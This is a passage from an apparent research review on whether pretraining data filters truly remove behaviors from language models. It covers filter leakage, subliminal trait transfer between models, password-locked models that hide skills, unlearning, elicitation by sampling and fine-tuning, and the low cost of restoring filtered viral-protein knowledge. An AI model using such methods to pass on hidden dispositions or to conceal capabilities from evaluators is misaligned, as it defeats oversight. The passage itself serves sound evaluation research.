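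Both sides can use this result. Removing 2 percent of the documents cut the models' translation score by more than half. But the models could still translate after seeing a few examples, even though the filter had removed nearly all the text that demonstrates translation. They had learned each language separately and had apparently matched up much of the meaning on their own. Their translations kept the general meaning but lost details, such as the word "immediately" in a sentence about student grants. In another sentence, they translated "kids" as the German word for "family."

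Shao and colleagues then restored only the parallel documents, which pair text in one language with its translation in the other. These were 14 percent of the removed material, and restoring them brought the score back up to 20.2. So a filter that caught only the other 86 percent of the bilingual documents would have lowered the score by just a tenth or so. Restoring the documents that mix languages without translating, which were 72 percent of the removed material, raised the score to only 12.4. The usual measure of how much a filter catches counts all target documents equally, so it would have been badly misleading here. A filter for abusive text could fail in the same way if it caught nearly all the swearing but missed a few threads in which people explain what makes an insult hurt.

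### Inference from scattered hints

A model might also work out something that appears nowhere in its training text. A developer could delete every statement of a dangerous fact but leave, say, descriptions of standard laboratory procedures that together imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can make this kind of inference. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the distances and directions between known cities and places with meaningless labels such as "City 50337." One of these places was Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one, so no single distance revealed the answer, and the researchers added noise to the measurements.

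The researchers trained ten models on about 5,000 such statements for each of five hidden cities, then asked them directly which city each label stood for. The models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. They also assigned 57 percent probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. The questions included no distances and the models wrote out no reasoning, so they must have worked out the location during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training statements into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it essentially failed.

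GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. That suggests the ability grows with scale, but two models with undisclosed designs are thin evidence for a trend. Results on harder tasks were unreliable. The models could often state a simple rule such as "add 14" after seeing only inputs and outputs, but struggled with more complicated rules. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where it mattered for safety, because the inferences would be much more complex and the hints would be scattered among irrelevant documents. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

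### Traits in data that show no sign of them

Missed text, fragments and hints all have some connection to the behavior that a careful enough reader might notice. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, a model picks up a behavior from data that has no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenter instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats, and has it continue lists of random numbers. The experimenter then discards any output that contains anything but three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favorite animal.

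Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when both models started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the theory of why a shared base model matters. The theory is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs, whatever they are about, tends to move its weights in the same direction as the other's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. The instruction to love cats affects the teacher in nearly the same way as adding a fixed vector to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector because doing so helps it predict the numbers.

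If subliminal learning strictly requires the teacher and student to share starting weights, it doesn't threaten the pretraining of a filtered model, because no teacher shares the model's fresh random weights. It could still matter after pretraining. For example, a developer might fine-tune one copy of a filtered model on abusive messages to test a moderation system, and later use that copy to write arithmetic exercises for the main model. The exercises could pass on the abusive behavior even though a filter would find nothing wrong with them.

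Researchers disagree about how strict the condition is. Blank and colleagues tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families, and found no transfer in either direction. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and design, but it was usually much weaker than between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, 19 percent of students did, by a median of 0.8 points. A few of these gains were large, up to 61 points, but the largest often followed long training that also damaged the student's language.

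The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues got it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in about 50 percent of its answers when the opening instructions matched those in its fine-tuning, but in only 13 percent when there were no instructions, compared with 9 percent for the original model. Tang and colleagues contradict the LoRA finding, since they saw transfer in a small model after training all its weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the basic effect but reports none in one model, Ministral.

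Transfer is more reliable when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way of training one model on another. Tang and colleagues used this method on text from which they had removed every mention of bears, and a preference for bears still transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Transfer is easier to explain in this case, because words related to the favored animal were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the calculation. A developer who filters the text can therefore still pass on an unwanted preference through the teacher's probabilities.

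Subliminal learning has mostly transferred preferences among things the student already knew. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments cannot tell whether a student acquires the teacher's liking for owls or just a readiness to think of owls. It also mentions work in which a capability was transferred, but the capability was predicting the outputs of a small random network. None of this shows that a list of numbers could teach a model how to culture a pathogen. Subliminal learning poses a greater risk to a filter meant to keep out a disposition than to one meant to keep out knowledge, because a disposition may need no new facts.

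### Absence as a price

Some people accept these arguments without concluding that filtering fails. They give up the idea that there is a line between absent and suppressed behaviors, and say that there is only a price. Let $c(B,\theta)$ be the cost of the cheapest way to get behavior $B$ out of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $w$ be the most that a particular person or group will spend. To call the behavior absent is then shorthand for

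$$c(B,\theta) > w.$$

On this definition, a model can lack a behavior for a hobbyist with $100 and have it for a company with $1 million. It can also acquire the behavior without any change to its weights, if computing gets cheaper or somebody publishes a good dataset. Even a network with random weights can be given the behavior for the cost of training it from scratch, so no behavior is absent for someone with unlimited money. Research that reports the cost of recovering a behavior already fits this view. Glarou and Jaggi, for instance, aim to make unwanted capabilities harder to acquire, though they don't argue that absence is just a high price.

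The view is attractive because it relies on a quantity that evaluators can estimate and that developers need to know before they release a model. But nobody knows the true value of $c$, only the cost of the cheapest method found so far. Two models might each cost $10,000 to turn abusive today. If the first has learned abuse and a safeguard holds it back, somebody may discover a prompt next month that brings the cost down to nothing. If the second never learned it, anyone who wants the behavior still has to supply the missing content, so no prompt can bring the cost below what that takes.

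Even if what matters in the end is how hard it is to get a behavior from a model, the distinction between absent and suppressed behaviors is still useful because it helps predict how long that difficulty will last. The difficulty alone doesn't show whether a behavior is absent or suppressed. Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model, for example, had processed medical documents throughout its training.

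### How far better filters answer the case

People who think filtering prevents learning can reply that missed text is an engineering problem. When Rathi and Radford tested random filter errors, the first few errors did the most damage, so improving an already good filter should help a lot. Their own filter could be improved, since it still disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. A developer can also lower the filter's threshold so that it removes more text, though some of that text will be permitted. Rathi and Radford found that larger models could largely make up for this loss, although stricter filters made models somewhat worse at everything.

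Shilov and colleagues go further and try to make missed text harmless. They reserve a small part of the network for the target domain, let labeled target text change only that part, and erase it after training. Unlabeled target text also mainly changes the reserved part, presumably because that part is already the best at predicting it. In tests on models with 8 to 64 million weights, less target knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models than in smaller ones. This is the opposite of the trend that makes missed text worrying, though all of these models are tiny. In a larger test on Wikipedia, the method also made training on general knowledge about 6 percent slower.

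Finer filters also deal with many fragments. GPT-2 learned French partly from phrases inside English sentences, which a token-level filter could have blanked out. But such a filter cannot recognize text that teaches a behavior without looking like it. Rathi and Radford concede that their classifier may miss some highly influential tokens, and the translation experiment shows that models can build part of a skill from documents that no sensible filter would remove.

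The reply is most convincing for precise facts. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, and the distances only had to single it out from the other cities the model had learned about. Picking one city out of about a thousand takes ten bits of information, which 5,000 noisy measurements can easily provide. But a model usually can't calculate a drug's dose or a particular microbe's growth temperature from related facts, so it has to be trained on text that states them. A filter that removes every statement of such a fact probably keeps the model from learning it.

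But many behaviors that developers worry about draw on knowledge they want the model to keep. A model that understands operating systems and can program well has most of what it needs to write malware, and a model that has learned from novels how people hurt each other has most of what it needs to be abusive. A developer can't filter out that knowledge without giving up the retained domain. Better text filters also don't prevent subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with about the same measured preference could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on how their training documents had expressed it. A developer who trains a filtered model on another model's output therefore has to check how that model was trained as well as what it wrote.

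## What failed prompting can show

Prompting is the easiest way to look for a behavior in a filtered model. How strongly a failure suggests absence depends on how often the same prompts would work on a model that had the behavior. Suppose they bring out a suppressed behavior four times in five. A failure is then certain if the behavior is absent and has a 20 percent chance if it is suppressed, so an evaluator who started at even odds should move to five to one in favor of absence. If the prompts work only one time in ten, the odds move to ten to nine, a change hardly worth reporting. Stronger prompting makes a failure more informative, but it also supplies more of the behavior itself, so a success becomes harder to interpret.

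### What each kind of prompt supplies

A direct request gives the model little more than the name of the behavior. It can also fail with a base model, which continues text and may follow "Write an insult" with another worksheet exercise. A role or setting, such as a heckler at a comedy club, gives the model a situation where the behavior would fit, but still none of the behavior's content.

An evaluator who tests a model only without worked examples may wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to give the opposite of a word. It scored 0 percent with no examples in the prompt, 30.8 percent with one, 83.2 percent with four and 95.5 percent with 32. A list of 32 pairs doesn't contain the opposites of other words, so the model must already have learned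 those. The examples mainly showed it which task to do.

Drawing many samples adds almost no information to the answer. Keeping one of 10,000 answers adds at most $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13$ bits. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models with refusal training, without trying to bypass that training. They first took each model's single most predictable answer to each request, then drew 10,000 random ones. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6 to 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five.

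Another model judged the answers, and 10,000 samples per request gave it 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that would be enough to put 63 percent of requests on the list. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on answers like Olmo's. Repeated sampling is useless, though, on a test that a model can pass by luck, because ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94 percent of the time.

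The most intensive form of prompting is automated search, in which a program tries out strings of characters and keeps those that bring the model closer to a chosen output. A failed search is better evidence of absence than a failed request, but when a search succeeds, the behavior may have come from the prompt rather than the model. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) shows that, in principle, this can happen even with a network that has random weights, which can carry out any computation if someone constructs a suitable code for its inputs and outputs.

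### How rare the behavior could still be

Suppose that an evaluator draws $n$ samples and the behavior never appears. If each sample shows it with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

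The first approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and the second because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3.0$.

With 10,000 clean samples, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300,000 occurrences over a billion uses. To lower the limit to one expected occurrence in a billion uses, the evaluator would need three billion clean samples. The 300,000 figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the true rate may be zero.

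Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were as well as how many patients took part. Detection matters here too, because if a grader catches only a share $s$ of the occurrences, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$. For example, if the grader misses 40 percent of insults, the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000.

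Having independent samples matters even more. An evaluator may reach 10,000 samples by running 100 prompts 100 times each. If the behavior depends mostly on the prompt, the evaluator effectively has only 100 observations, and 3 percent of prompts of that kind could still trigger the behavior every time.

### Why the limit covers only the prompts sampled

The model that wrote no insults in a million ordinary conversations very probably writes them in fewer than 3 in a million such conversations. That estimate still holds if the model produces a cutting remark the first time a user asks for one, because the sample included no requests for insults. A password-locked model could likewise never show the locked behavior through any number of prompts without the password.

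In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) formally define the probability of a rare behavior as a property of the model together with a set of prompts. They generated prompts from the vocabularies of several other models and estimated how often the answers became extremely long or repetitive. The estimates differed substantially between sets of prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

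The natural remedy is to sample the prompts that people will use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2, mainly, it seems, because the test setup differed from the real product.

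Outsiders can't get such conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried about 100,000 public ones from 2023 and 2024 in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. By the formula above, a sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of including, at least once, a behavior that occurs at a rate of 0.003 percent. The old conversations predicted ordinary chat failures fairly well. They did much worse on failures involving tool use and longer tasks, which people rarely asked of chatbots in 2023.

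This method cannot find very rare behaviors. OpenAI puts its limit at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A run of a million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it. And if a new model attracts a new kind of user, such as people who have heard that it can be made abusive, last year's conversations won't include their prompts.

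### Forecasting behavior that has not yet appeared

A clean record is less empty if the evaluator looks at probabilities as well as outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked out for each prompt the probability $p$ that the model would produce the unwanted output. They could often calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of a particular answer, without waiting for the answer to appear. They converted it to a score,

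$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and took the ten highest scores in the test set. Among such extreme cases, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ tends to fall along a straight line as $\psi$ rises. By extending the line, they estimated the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of settings, 72 percent came that close, and 34 percent were too low. The method assumes that the large set contains the same kinds of prompts as the small one, so it extends the sampling limit to more uses but not to new kinds of use.

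Evaluators can also estimate a small probability with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, then gave each answer less weight according to how much the alteration had raised its probability. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples of rare behaviors, and none of the earlier training methods beat simply collecting real examples by sampling and fine-tuning the model on them. That approach needs some real examples to begin with, which an evaluator who has never seen the behavior doesn't have.

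A small probability of the right answer is also ambiguous for a filtered model. A model that has never read which drug treats a parasite still assigns some probability to the right name, as it does to every other name. The probability is useful when compared with those of wrong answers, and some exams allow this comparison directly.

### When the exam rewards something else

The format of a test can strongly affect its scores. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models WMDP-Bio, a weapons-related biology exam, and found that anyone who always picked the longest answer would score 46 percent. On the full exam, their unfiltered model scored 52.8 percent and the two main filtered models scored 39.9 and 41.2 percent. Always picking the longest answer requires no biology, yet it would score higher than both filtered models and within 7 points of the unfiltered one.

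To find the questions with such shortcuts, they gave three larger models the answer options without the questions. These models scored between 50 and 55 percent, about twice what guessing would give. All three chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, and removing those left the 868 in the shortcut-resistant version.

The 405 questions tested more than skill at taking exams. On these questions the unfiltered model scored 73.3 percent, the strictly filtered one 49.1 and the other filtered one 56.8. Filtering lowered scores by 17 to 24 points here, compared with 8 or 9 on the questions that remained. If the shortcuts had required no biology, the filtered models should have used them about as well as the unfiltered one. Some sets of options probably revealed the answer only to a reader who knew the subject, for instance because just one of the four was a true statement. The shortcut-resistant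 exam is a cleaner test, but it also seems to leave out some of the knowledge that filtering removed.

In the fill-in version (the completion questions), O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer separately. For an answer $a$ with $|a|$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t \mid \text{question}, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

and the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by $|a|$ keeps the length of an answer from deciding the matter. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

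O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their attack on the models' activations taught a test trick, since it worked on multiple-choice questions but not on fill-in questions. The attack's 32 practice questions are a further reason to accept this. Their answers contain at most 64 bits of information and don't include the facts needed for the other questions. Any improvement on the rest of the exam therefore came either from knowledge already in the network or from a general method of choosing among options, and only the method would stop working once the options were hidden.

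This argument is weaker because the fill-in exam is hard even for the unfiltered model, which scored only 11 points above chance. An attack therefore had less knowledge to reveal and may have been harder to optimize. One could test this directly by attacking the model and then showing it the answer options without the questions. If its score stayed high, the attack had taught it a trick for picking answers from the options alone.

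### When the prompt contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues also tested what a filtered model can do with text that it was never trained on. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers in the target domain. An expert was supposed to know the answer without the abstract, while a layperson was supposed to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models got only the question in the closed-book test, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models scored near chance on the closed-book test and close to the unfiltered model on the open-book test.

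One can take this as evidence that the filtered models had the ability all along. They could follow technical prose full of terms that the filter had largely kept out of their training, match it to a question and pick out the relevant fact. A person who wants help with a weapon doesn't care whether a fact comes from the model's weights or from a search engine, so if a model can find and use papers by itself, it has the knowledge in practice.

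The other interpretation is that the models read the answer in the abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract, so answering them correctly doesn't show prior knowledge of the biology. The abstract supplies the missing content, just as a pasted page of insults would. If the facts are absent, we would also expect the models to need a new abstract for every question, as they do.

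The second interpretation is the better one for knowledge, but the case is less clear for skills. A filtered model that could read a laboratory manual and then diagnose a failed experiment the manual doesn't mention would be contributing something of its own, which the open-book test didn't measure. The filtered models still scored slightly below the unfiltered one on that test, perhaps because the unfiltered model could combine the abstract with what it had learned in training. One could test this with abstracts about invented organisms, which no model could have learned about in training. If the gap disappeared, it had come from background knowledge, but if it remained, filtering had made the models worse at reading biology.

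O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. If the weights are public, anyone can supply the model with the papers. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can search for the papers could read them without the model's help, so the model may add little.

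### Models trained only on old text

The best control for a test with examples in the prompt is a fluent model that could not have learned the ability in training. Such models now exist for modern subjects. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

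They then tested whether models of this kind could learn to program from examples. They gave each model a few randomly chosen functions in Python, which first appeared in 1991, and 100 attempts at every problem in a standard programming test. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than matching models trained on modern text, though the number rose slowly with model size. Every correct program from the old-text models was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

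Levine and colleagues' best example is a cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoder and correctly changed one plus sign to a minus. They think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the line that shifts each letter has only four arithmetic signs, so there are perhaps twenty ways to swap one of them for another. A model that copied the encoder and changed a sign at random could easily find the right version in 100 attempts. The prompt supplied nearly all of the program, and using a test to pick out the correct attempt supplied a few more bits of information.

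Even a simple date cutoff is hard to enforce, because documents with wrong dates or later introductions can slip through. The 13-billion-weight old-text model therefore knows some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, though that is a long way from knowing Python. Some of the programming gap between the old-text model and its modern twin may also come from bad transcription rather than the missing subject. Software had to transcribe the old books from scans, and in a separate experiment models learned only 30 percent as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones, or about 70 percent after simple cleaning.

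Even so, these models give a rough idea of what a model can learn from a handful of examples. Suppose a developer filters all computer code out of a modern training set, and the resulting model writes one-line programs after seeing a few examples. This would not show that code had slipped through the filter, because a model trained on text from before 1931 can do the same. If the filtered model wrote longer programs that differed greatly from the examples, leaked code would become a more likely explanation, though the model could also have learned much of the logic of programming from manuals and mathematics that the filter let through.

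## Whether fine-tuning uncovers a behavior or teaches it

Fine-tuning is probably the most powerful way to bring out a hidden behavior, but the training data can also teach the behavior. If a filtered model becomes abusive after training on abusive texts, it may have already had the behavior or learned it from the texts, and the abuse looks the same in both cases. Filtered models usually improve when researchers train them on the removed material, and much of the disagreement about filtering is over how to interpret that improvement.

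### The wrapper hypothesis

The clearest model of suppression comes from a 2023 study by Samyak Jain and colleagues of how fine-tuning affects abilities a network already has. They proposed that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper," a small change that determines whether the network uses an ability, and rarely removes the ability itself. Greenblatt and colleagues cite this work for the finding that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which further training can easily undo.

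Suppose a model learned to insult people from novels and forums, and its developer then fine-tuned it to be polite. If the wrapper hypothesis is right, the insults are still in the network, and a little more training should make the model produce them again. The training examples don't have to contain insults, so their subject should hardly matter, and training on insults about cooking should also bring back insults about driving. A model that never learned to insult anyone should instead need many examples containing insults, and it should learn best the kinds they covered.

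Filtering doesn't teach a model to withhold anything, so it adds no wrapper. But developers usually post-train a filtered model before they release it, and refusal training could add a wrapper that suppresses what the model learned from data the filter missed. The released model can therefore lack most of a behavior and suppress the rest.

### Training on unrelated text

Text with no target content can't teach the target behavior, so if a model shows the behavior after training on such text, it probably already had it. O'Brien and colleagues used this reasoning when they trained models on Wikipedia articles, which restored the behavior in circuit-broken models but not in filtered ones.

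The failure to revive the filtered models is weaker evidence of absence than it looks, because some suppressed skills stay hidden after unrelated training. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning password-locked models on a subject they had not locked did little to restore performance on the locked subjects. So the Wikipedia result rules out a barrier as fragile as circuit breaking, but not one as sturdy as a password lock. This is only a modest worry for filtered models, because nothing in ordinary pretraining obviously creates such a lock.

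Improvement on the target task after unrelated training can also be misleading, because the training may have improved a general skill that the task uses without recovering anything specific to the target domain.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

An evaluator can train on the target domain itself if the test covers different facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed a test of this kind for unlearning. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that a model couldn't guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the model's weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if

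$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the true year had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights would not have differed in any predictable way.

The definition carries over to filtering. If $D_f$ is the filtered training set and $\theta_f$ the weights that come from it, then

$$I(\theta_f;Y)\le I(D_f;Y),$$

because training can't create information about $Y$ that the data lack. This is the argument for absence in its exact form: a fact that leaves no trace in the filtered text leaves none in the weights. The argument fails as soon as the filter misses a sentence that states the fact, or a set of hints that point to it, since the right-hand side is then above zero.

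Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate them with an attack. They divide a set of independent facts into five groups of 157, fine-tune the unlearned model on four groups (628 facts) and test it on the fifth. A model can't work out the year of one event from the year of an unrelated one, so any improvement on the test facts must come from undoing whatever kept the model from using what it already knew.

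Deeb and Roger tried this mainly on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, after applying three unlearning methods. The facts came from a list of twentieth-century events, a general-knowledge exam and a version of the weapons exam without overlapping questions. The attack returned scores close to their original level every time. The recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's score after the attack divided by the original model's score after the same training, was at least 88 percent.

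That figure makes recovery look slightly more complete than it was, because guessing earns 25 percent on a four-option question. If the original model scored 70 percent, an unlearned model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 36 percent. A rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 62 percent, which is 81 percent of the original model's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there.

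To check that their test didn't find knowledge where there was none, Deeb and Roger also invented people with random birth years. They trained a model that had never learned these birth years on four groups of them and tested it on the fifth. It scored at most 31.2 percent. This was the best result from several training settings, so much of the excess over the 25 percent expected from guessing is probably luck. They then taught a model the birth years by fine-tuning and applied unlearning. For two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent, close to what guessing would give if the model knew nearly all the answers before unlearning. Those two methods therefore seem to have removed the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored them only superficially, which fits the wrapper hypothesis, and warn that researchers who test unlearning on freshly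 taught facts may overrate how well it works.

They also built a case in which they knew the facts had survived. They taught a model birth years while changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 percent. They then applied unlearning to some of the birth years while changing only the second half. The score on the targeted years fell to 35 percent, and the attack quickly raised it to 83 percent.

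The attack can still miss hidden facts. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the network, recovering some would not recover the others. The method also needs facts that don't help a model guess one another, which Deeb and Roger say rules out skills such as coding. It would also rule out insults, because a model that learns to mock someone's cooking has learned much of what it needs to mock their driving.

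The same test would work well for factual knowledge in a filtered model. An evaluator could train the filtered model and its unfiltered twin on half the facts in an exam, then test both on the other half. If the filtered model caught up with its twin, the facts were already in it before this training. If both improved by the same amount, they had probably just become better at taking the exam. The 305-million-token attack by O'Brien and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because the exam questions came from the same body of papers as the training text.

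### How small a change is enough

Another way to keep fine-tuning from teaching a behavior is to train very few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. If each weight takes 16 bits, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, about two sentences of plain text. That is too little to hold a body of knowledge, so most of what the improved model could do must already have been in the other weights.

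Still, 100 weights, or 200 bytes, could in principle store most of the answer key to an exam with 868 four-option questions, which takes only $868\times2=1{,}736$ bits. The evaluator therefore has to test on questions not used in training. If the fine-tuning fails, that is only weak evidence that the behavior is absent, because a better choice of weights might have worked.

*Bits That Count* measures how much a model absorbs from fine-tuning instead of limiting it. Its measure, excess description length, takes the model's loss on each training example when it first sees it, subtracts the finished model's loss on similar examples, and adds up the differences. The total stays small if the loss drops sharply after a few examples, but grows with every batch if the loss declines slowly. Eliciting an existing behavior and teaching a new one produce different patterns in this measure.

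For a filtered model, counting bits of information in the fine-tuning data would be fairer than counting tokens, because 10,000 tokens that repeat one lesson teach less than 10,000 that cover many. But a capable model can learn a simple new rule from very few bits, so a small total is convincing evidence that fine-tuning uncovered a behavior only when the behavior is too complex for those bits to describe.

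### Practice on models that hide a skill

In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with password-locked models, a coding model with 7 billion weights imitated a much weaker model unless it received the password. Fine-tuning on good programs, without the password, recovered most of the skill. Training repeatedly on a single program was often enough, and 512 programs did little better than four. One program can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill.

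Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorize. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the kind of task as well as on whether the model has the skill. If an evaluator treats four examples as the sign of suppression in one field, they can't assume the same number applies in another.

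As a check, the locked models were fine-tuned on answers from the same weak model they already imitated. Their scores rose slightly on two of four tasks, even though those answers supplied nothing useful. Training on examples from one part of a locked subject usually unlocked the rest, even when each part had its own password. The wrapper hypothesis predicts these results.

The failures are at least as useful to someone testing a filtered model. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models became better than Llama but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many examples they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to reward correct answers, failed when the locked model almost never got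 anything right. For example, it recovered little mathematical ability from a model that imitated a very poor mathematician. A filtered model may well have the same problem, since it can't be rewarded for something it never does by chance.

One objection is that a lock added by late fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training tiny models with 18 million weights to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They taught some of the models from the start to perform properly only when given a password. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterward, but the total was still small, so locking a model during pretraining did not make it much harder to unlock.

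These experiments date from 2024, and researchers have since developed other ways to hide a model's skills. Hofstätter and colleagues used circuit breaking, which gives evaluators a different barrier to practice on.

### How much it cost to restore viral proteins

The protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows what careful measurement of recovery can reveal. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each, using four nested filters. The narrowest removed proteins from the virus families that infect humans, or 0.11 percent of all sequences. The second removed those from families that infect any organism with complex cells, such as animals and plants. The third removed all viral proteins, and the fourth also removed every protein that closely resembled one, for a total of 4.8 percent. At 650 million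 weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but worsened predictions of viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

They also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, using a rank correlation that is 1 if a model puts the mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Removing all viral proteins lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 in the largest model, but made no clear difference in models with 150 million weights or fewer. It hardly changed the correlation for non-viral proteins.

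The damage also showed up inside the network. Maiwald and colleagues trained a probe to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, using the network's attention patterns (how strongly it links each pair of positions). They trained the probe on only 20 non-viral proteins, so it could not have learned how viral proteins fold. In the largest model, filtering lowered the probe's precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on others. If filtering had only kept the model from expressing what it knew, the probe should have done equally well on the filtered model and its unfiltered twin. The drop suggests that some of the information was missing, though probably not most of it. Deeb and Roger warn that a probe can miss knowledge stored in the weights, as happened with one unlearning method where clever prompts could still extract the knowledge.

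To measure recovery, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the removed proteins and checked at intervals whether they had caught up with their twins. The costliest case was predicting the sequences of phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses with the largest model. This took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the computation $C$ needed to train $N$ weights on $D$ tokens is

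$$C\approx 6ND.$$

For a model with 3 billion weights, the range comes to roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens. Maiwald and colleagues estimate the cost at $47 to $79. The range is wide because they scored the largest model at only four points during fine-tuning. Mutation prediction recovered sooner, after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $24 at the same prices.

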